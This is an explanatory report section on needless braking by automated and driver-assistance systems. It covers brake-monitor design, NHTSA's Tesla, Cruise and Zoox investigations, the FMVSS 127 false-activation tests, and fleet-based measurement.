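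Braking is "needless" here if the car got through the scene without an incident when the brake was not applied. Some of this braking may have been sensible caution, but much of it was not, at least in the first version, where the main cause was cars parked at the kerb. When a parked car is seen at an angle, the detector draws a box wider than the car, and the corner of the box can extend into the planned path. Hiratsuka and colleagues responded by using only the middle 40% of each box's lower edge and narrowing the corridor from 1.6 to 1.3 metres on either side.

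Half of the 12 at-fault collisions that remained in the first run with the brake involved obstacles about 2 metres to the side, which entered the narrower corridor too late or never. Raising the braking threshold to 4 metres per second squared looks better than narrowing the corridor, since in the replay it kept all the timely interventions and slightly reduced the needless ones.

### Why the brake cannot undo a needless stop

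The emergency brake can only slow the car. For each moment $\tau$ seconds ahead, the car covers the distance

$$\min\big(w(\tau),\, u(\tau)\big)$$

where $w$ is the distance that the policy planned and $u$ is the most that the brake allows. If the policy overlooks a stopped lorry and plans to cover 20 metres, a limit of 8 metres overrides it. If the policy stops for nothing, $w$ is zero and so is the minimum, even when the brake's own detector correctly finds an empty road.

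For the same reason, adding a brake reduces missed hazards but can increase needless braking. In an invented example, the policy misses 1 hazard in 100 and the brake misses 30% of hazards. If their errors are independent, the car misses only 3 hazards in 1,000. If the policy brakes needlessly once every 100 miles and the brake does so twice, the car brakes needlessly up to three times every 100 miles. Independence is an optimistic assumption for Hiratsuka and colleagues' system, because its policy and brake use the same front camera.

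To cancel a needless stop, a monitor would have to override the policy and keep the car moving. Its missed detections would then cause collisions that the policy was about to prevent. A safer option might be to train the policy to be less hesitant once a reliable brake is in place, as Gao and colleagues did with openpilot, which kept its separate braking rule.

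## Evidence from public roads: complaints, investigations and recalls

Evidence of needless braking on public roads comes from drivers' complaints, crash reports and data that regulators obtain from manufacturers. The US regulator, NHTSA, has investigated such braking in Tesla's driver-assistance systems and in the self-driving cars of Cruise and Zoox.

### The Tesla investigation

NHTSA opened its Tesla investigation on 16 February 2022, after owners of 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars complained of sudden braking for no visible reason. It closed the investigation without a recall on 29 June 2026 and announced the closure on 2 July (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). The investigation covered an estimated 416,000 cars when it opened and 695,000 when it closed.

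Typically, a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, and the driver saw no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars did not stop completely or leave their lane, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

A loss of 15 mph over two seconds, the middle of those ranges, is a deceleration of about 3.4 metres per second squared, close to the 3.5 that *Check Your Blind Spots* counts as hard braking. Most following drivers still have time to react. The gap behind the car shrinks by about 7 metres during the braking, then by about 7 metres a second until the following driver reacts. At 70 mph, a driver two seconds behind has a gap of 63 metres, which leaves about eight seconds to react after the braking ends. A driver 15 metres behind has just over one second to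 react after the braking ends.

NHTSA cited the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers" when it closed the case, but added that closing it was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

### What a complaint count can show

NHTSA received 1,182 complaints, and Tesla had 25,731 reports. After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted 25,900, so fewer than one in twenty of the known reports had reached the regulator. NHTSA also lists 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers but doesn't explain which reports they belong to. If these numbers cover all the reports, only about one car in 200 was the subject of any report, and those cars had seven each on average. That would fit the early complaints, in which drivers often described repeated braking on a single drive.

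None of these figures is a rate of needless braking. The expected number of complaints is

$$C = M\,\lambda\,r$$

where $M$ is the number of miles driven with the system on, $\lambda$ is the number of needless braking events per mile, and $r$ is the share of events that drivers report. NHTSA has published $C$ but neither $M$ nor $r$.

The 45 incidents that NHTSA lists for 2024 are consistent with very different rates of needless braking, depending on what share of events drivers reported. Assuming each of the 695,000 cars drove 5,000 miles that year with driver assistance on, a car braked needlessly about once every 770,000 miles if drivers reported one event in 100, and about once every 770 miles if they reported one in 100,000.

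Reporting habits also change over time. When NHTSA opened the case, it had received 354 complaints over nine months, or about nine a week (its closing document gives 314 for the same date). By 4 May 2022 it had 758 (NHTSA, 2022), so about 37 a week had arrived since the opening. News of the investigation probably prompted owners to report braking they had already experienced. The cars are unlikely to have become four times worse, because Tesla had released software updates in February and March to reduce the unexpected slowing. NHTSA notes that complaints coincided with an earlier recall, the opening of the case and media coverage.

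Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first part of 2026. Software improvements are a plausible explanation, and such a steep, lasting decline is some evidence for them. But some owners may have stopped using the system, learned to expect the braking, or decided that another complaint was pointless. Without mileage data and a stable reporting rate, nobody can tell how much of the decline came from better software.

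Complaints are more useful for finding patterns that engineers can investigate. Tesla's complaint and field data partly coincided with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. That timing and drivers' mentions of shadows suggest that perception errors caused some of the braking. The evidence is not conclusive, because the number of these cars on the road was also growing and drivers can't see what the software detected.

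### Which system braked, and whether it had learned to

NHTSA's final description of the problem covers the driver-assistance features Autopilot, Full Self-Driving and Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which maintains a set speed and slows for vehicles ahead. It excludes automatic emergency braking. The boundary was less clear during the investigation, when NHTSA also asked Tesla about false collision warnings and unnecessary emergency braking (*Information Request ID PE22-002-02*, 2024).

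In that letter, NHTSA also asked Tesla whether Full Self-Driving was active in each incident, whether emergency braking had activated, and what target the car had detected. These details would best distinguish the possible faults. A vehicle logged in an empty lane would point to a false detection, while a lane correctly logged as empty would make the planner the more likely source. NHTSA's closing document does not include Tesla's answers.

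The letter mentions 148 video clips "determined to be false positive slowdowns" in an earlier review. A reviewer's judgment of a recording is better evidence than a driver's memory. But the letter gives neither the number of clips reviewed nor the miles they came from, so we can't calculate a rate from them either.

The public record does not establish that behavioural cloning caused any of this braking. According to Fortune, Tesla kept its hand-written highway rules until late 2024, well after most of the complaints. If a camera-based detector, which is itself a trained network, detects an object that isn't there and a hand-written rule applies the brakes, the braking was not learned by imitating human drivers. The few reports since late 2024 could have involved learned highway driving, though those owners may have been using Autopilot or cruise control instead.

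The investigation also produced no separate finding on Tesla's newer end-to-end software. NHTSA had asked for data on 2023 and 2024 cars for comparison, but its closing document gives no results for them. Its later inquiry into Full Self-Driving, which began with possible traffic violations, concerns a different kind of error.

### Cruise: braking with someone close behind

Robotaxis from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, sometimes braked hard when another road user approached quickly from behind, leaving that person less room to stop. NHTSA opened an investigation in December 2022 after three rear-end collisions of this kind, all with a safety driver in the Cruise car.

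Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) lists several possible causes. The software could wrongly predict where the person behind would go. The sensors could also measure less precisely when that person was very close, or the car could respond mistakenly to a supposed risk ahead, unrelated to the person behind. A better object detector might help with the imprecise measurements, but it would not by itself correct a wrong prediction about a cyclist the car had detected correctly.

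NHTSA examined 7,632 hard-braking events and concluded that Cruise cars had contributed to ten crashes. Four of the crashes injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Cruise's data covered any braking that exceeded certain thresholds, "without regard to the appropriateness of the braking", so the total includes stops that prevented a collision and is not a count of false positives.

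This makes the danger of needless braking hard to estimate. There was about one crash for every 760 hard brakes. If a tenth of the braking was needless and all ten crashes came from that tenth, there was one crash for every 76 needless brakes. If most of the braking was needless, the risk per needless brake was much closer to one in 760.

NHTSA also looked at Cruise cars that became immobilised in traffic. Some of these stops may resemble the failures to set off in the simulator experiments, but NHTSA does not classify them by cause. None of the incidents it reviewed led to a crash or injury. NHTSA concluded that the risk depended heavily on where the car had stopped and how easily others could see it.

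Cruise recalled the software on all 1,194 of its cars in August 2024, after NHTSA asked it to. It had already updated the software, with changes to perception, prediction and planning. Cruise disputed NHTSA's conclusion and maintained that unexpected braking was much less common in its cars than among human drivers. It published no rates in the recall report, so outsiders cannot check whether it used the same definition of unexpected braking for its cars and for human drivers. The company linked eight collisions to the problem, two fewer than NHTSA did.

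### Zoox: braking for a cyclist who was not in the way

Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, had two similar crashes within a week in April 2024, both involving test cars with safety drivers. In Las Vegas, a motorcyclist was accelerating, apparently to overtake, when the Zoox car braked too hard for a bicyclist alongside. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly and crossed behind the car from left to right. According to Zoox, the software wrongly expected a collision and braked, and the motorcycle hit the car. Claims Journal (2025) reported that both motorcyclists were injured.

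These were false positive responses to real people. In Las Vegas, a vehicle braked harder than necessary for a bicyclist, and in San Francisco, the driving system wrongly predicted a collision. A test that injects nonexistent objects into the policy's input would not have found either problem.

NHTSA linked Zoox's hard braking to four collisions, all with vulnerable road users, three of whom were injured. Zoox recalled the software on 258 vehicles in March 2025, four months after it had finished updating them. It had argued that neither problem was a defect, because the situations were rare and the consequences mild. It also told NHTSA that neither problem had recurred after 28 April 2024 or had occurred in its driverless test cars. Zoox's account to NHTSA does not include the number of miles driven without either problem, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is.

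The public filings do not make clear whether either company had trained its planner by cloning. Cruise's repairs involved separate perception, prediction and planning components, which suggests that it did not use a single end-to-end network. Any of those components could still have been learned, but a learned planner need not have been trained by cloning. The filings on Zoox do not explain how its planner worked or specify whether a separate safety system applied the brakes.

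| | Tesla | Cruise | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered | 695,000 | 1,194 | 258 |
| Main evidence | Complaints and manufacturer's reports | Hard-braking data and crash reports | Hard-braking data and crash reports |
| Events | 25,900 reports | 7,632 hard brakes, needed or not | No total published |
| Crashes identified | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Outcome | Closed without a recall | Software recall | Software recall |

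The crash figures do not show that Tesla's braking was harmless and Cruise's and Zoox's dangerous. NHTSA opened the Cruise and Zoox cases because of crashes, which the companies had to report, whereas the Tesla case began with complaints. The traffic also differed. The complaints about Tesla came mostly from highways, where the driver could press the accelerator and the car behind was often far away. In the two April crashes, motorcycles were travelling fast and close behind the Zoox cars.

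### Rear-end crashes as a measure

The number of times an automated car is struck from behind is an unreliable measure of needless braking, although such crashes are easier to verify than a driver's impression that the road was empty. A car can also be struck while it waits at a red light or stops for a pedestrian, and most needless braking causes no crash.

A fair comparison between automated cars and human drivers also requires similar streets, similar speeds and the same threshold for counting a crash. In an invented example, other vehicles strike an automated fleet from behind 20 times in 10 million miles, while police records show 12 such crashes for human drivers over the same distance on the same streets. If drivers report only 60% of these minor collisions to the police, the true human figure is also 20.

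Investigators would then have to examine the seconds before each impact and decide whether the braking was needed. NHTSA did some of this for Cruise and Zoox when it decided which crashes their braking had contributed to. It published those crash counts without the miles driven, so readers cannot calculate crash rates or compare them with those of human drivers.

### The false-activation tests in the US braking rule

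Unlike driver assistance and robotaxi software, automatic emergency braking has a formal pass-or-fail test for needless braking. The test is part of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), which NHTSA adopted in May 2024 for new cars and light trucks. The standard requires the system to brake for vehicles and pedestrians in a range of tests, and it limits braking when there is nothing to hit.

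In one of these situations, the car drives over a steel trench plate, which road crews lay over holes. The plate is 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick. Cars can safely drive over it, but a sensor may mistake it for an obstacle. In the other situation, the car drives between two parked vehicles. Under eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the system fails if its peak braking exceeds what manual braking would produce by 0.25 g or more, about 2.5 metres per second squared.

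A car can therefore brake needlessly and still pass the test. A car that slows steadily by 10 mph over two seconds decelerates at about 0.23 g. Some of the slowing that Tesla drivers complained about would fall below the test's limit, even if the emergency brake had caused it.

The test conditions make the results repeatable but leave out many situations that could confuse a detector. The road must be dry, nearly level and free of debris, with no rain or fog. The car may not drive towards a low sun or pass under a bridge or overhead sign. Apart from the objects that a test specifies, nothing may stand within 7.4 metres of either side of the car's path. Some of the excluded situations are known triggers. *NHTSA*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line, reports that drivers commenting on braking rules for heavy trucks described false activations caused by the shadow of an overpass and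 by guardrails on a bend.

FMVSS 127 does not cover heavy trucks. Since May 2023, NHTSA has been investigating 18 complaints of false emergency braking in certain Freightliner trucks. Some of those trucks stopped completely in their lane.

The rule's other requirements may make false activations more likely. A car travelling at up to 80 km/h must stop for a stationary vehicle without help from the driver. From 80 km/h, assuming it can brake at 0.8 g, it must start braking at least 31 metres away, 1.4 seconds before it would otherwise hit the vehicle. An attentive driver might still be planning to steer round it then. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' group, has sued to block the rule. According to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, the group's president warns that without substantial changes, cars would behave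 unpredictably and erratically. The group has a commercial interest in a looser rule, but the trade-off is real. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

Most manufacturers currently have until 1 September 2029 to comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that date to September 2031. NHTSA says in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that current systems still have trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light. It is also asking for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. The extension is still a proposal, and the carmakers' lawsuit is pending.

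### Counting silently behind a human driver

Manufacturers could measure needless braking over far more miles by running a driving policy silently in customers' cars. The policy receives live sensor data and plans what it would do, but a person controls the car. The procedure could work like this:

1. The car flags any moment when the policy plans to brake hard and the driver does not brake within the next few seconds.
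2. It saves the sensor data from before and after that moment, along with the policy's plan and the objects it detected.
3. Reviewers decide whether the braking would have been justified.
4. The company divides the number of unjustified plans by the total miles driven with the policy running, including miles on which nothing happened.

The advantage is that a large fleet can supply many examples of a rare error. If 100,000 cars each drive 30 miles a day, they cover 3 million miles daily. A policy that would brake needlessly once every 10,000 miles would produce about 300 cases a day, enough to compare software versions or to find out whether shadows are a common trigger. The saved detections would also help to distinguish detections of objects that weren't there from bad decisions about real objects.

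NHTSA asked for the deceleration and change in speed in each of the 148 Tesla clips, which suggests that the cars had really slowed down. The total is therefore probably not a count of this kind.

Silent running has the weakness of any open-loop test, because the policy's plans never affect what happens next. Suppose the policy would stop for an obstacle that isn't there and then fail to set off again. In the silent test, the human keeps driving, the false detection ends, and the policy soon receives a normal speed reading. The company records one brief disagreement instead of a car standing still in traffic. If the policy tends to copy the car's recent actions, steady human driving can even hide the fault entirely, because the policy then plans to keep going too.

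Filtering by what the driver did also introduces errors. If the driver slows for a junction just as the policy plans to brake for an object that isn't there, the car will not flag the policy's mistake. When the driver overlooks a pedestrian but no collision follows, the policy's plan to brake looks needless until a reviewer notices the pedestrian. The method also cannot show how a driver behind would have reacted to the braking.

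Some of these gaps close once the policy drives the car under supervision. The company could then count how often drivers press the accelerator soon after the car brakes, as many of the Tesla complainants did. This count would include braking that the policy's own earlier actions caused. It would miss needless slowing that drivers tolerate and include some justified stops that impatient drivers override, so reviewers would still need to check a sample of the recordings.
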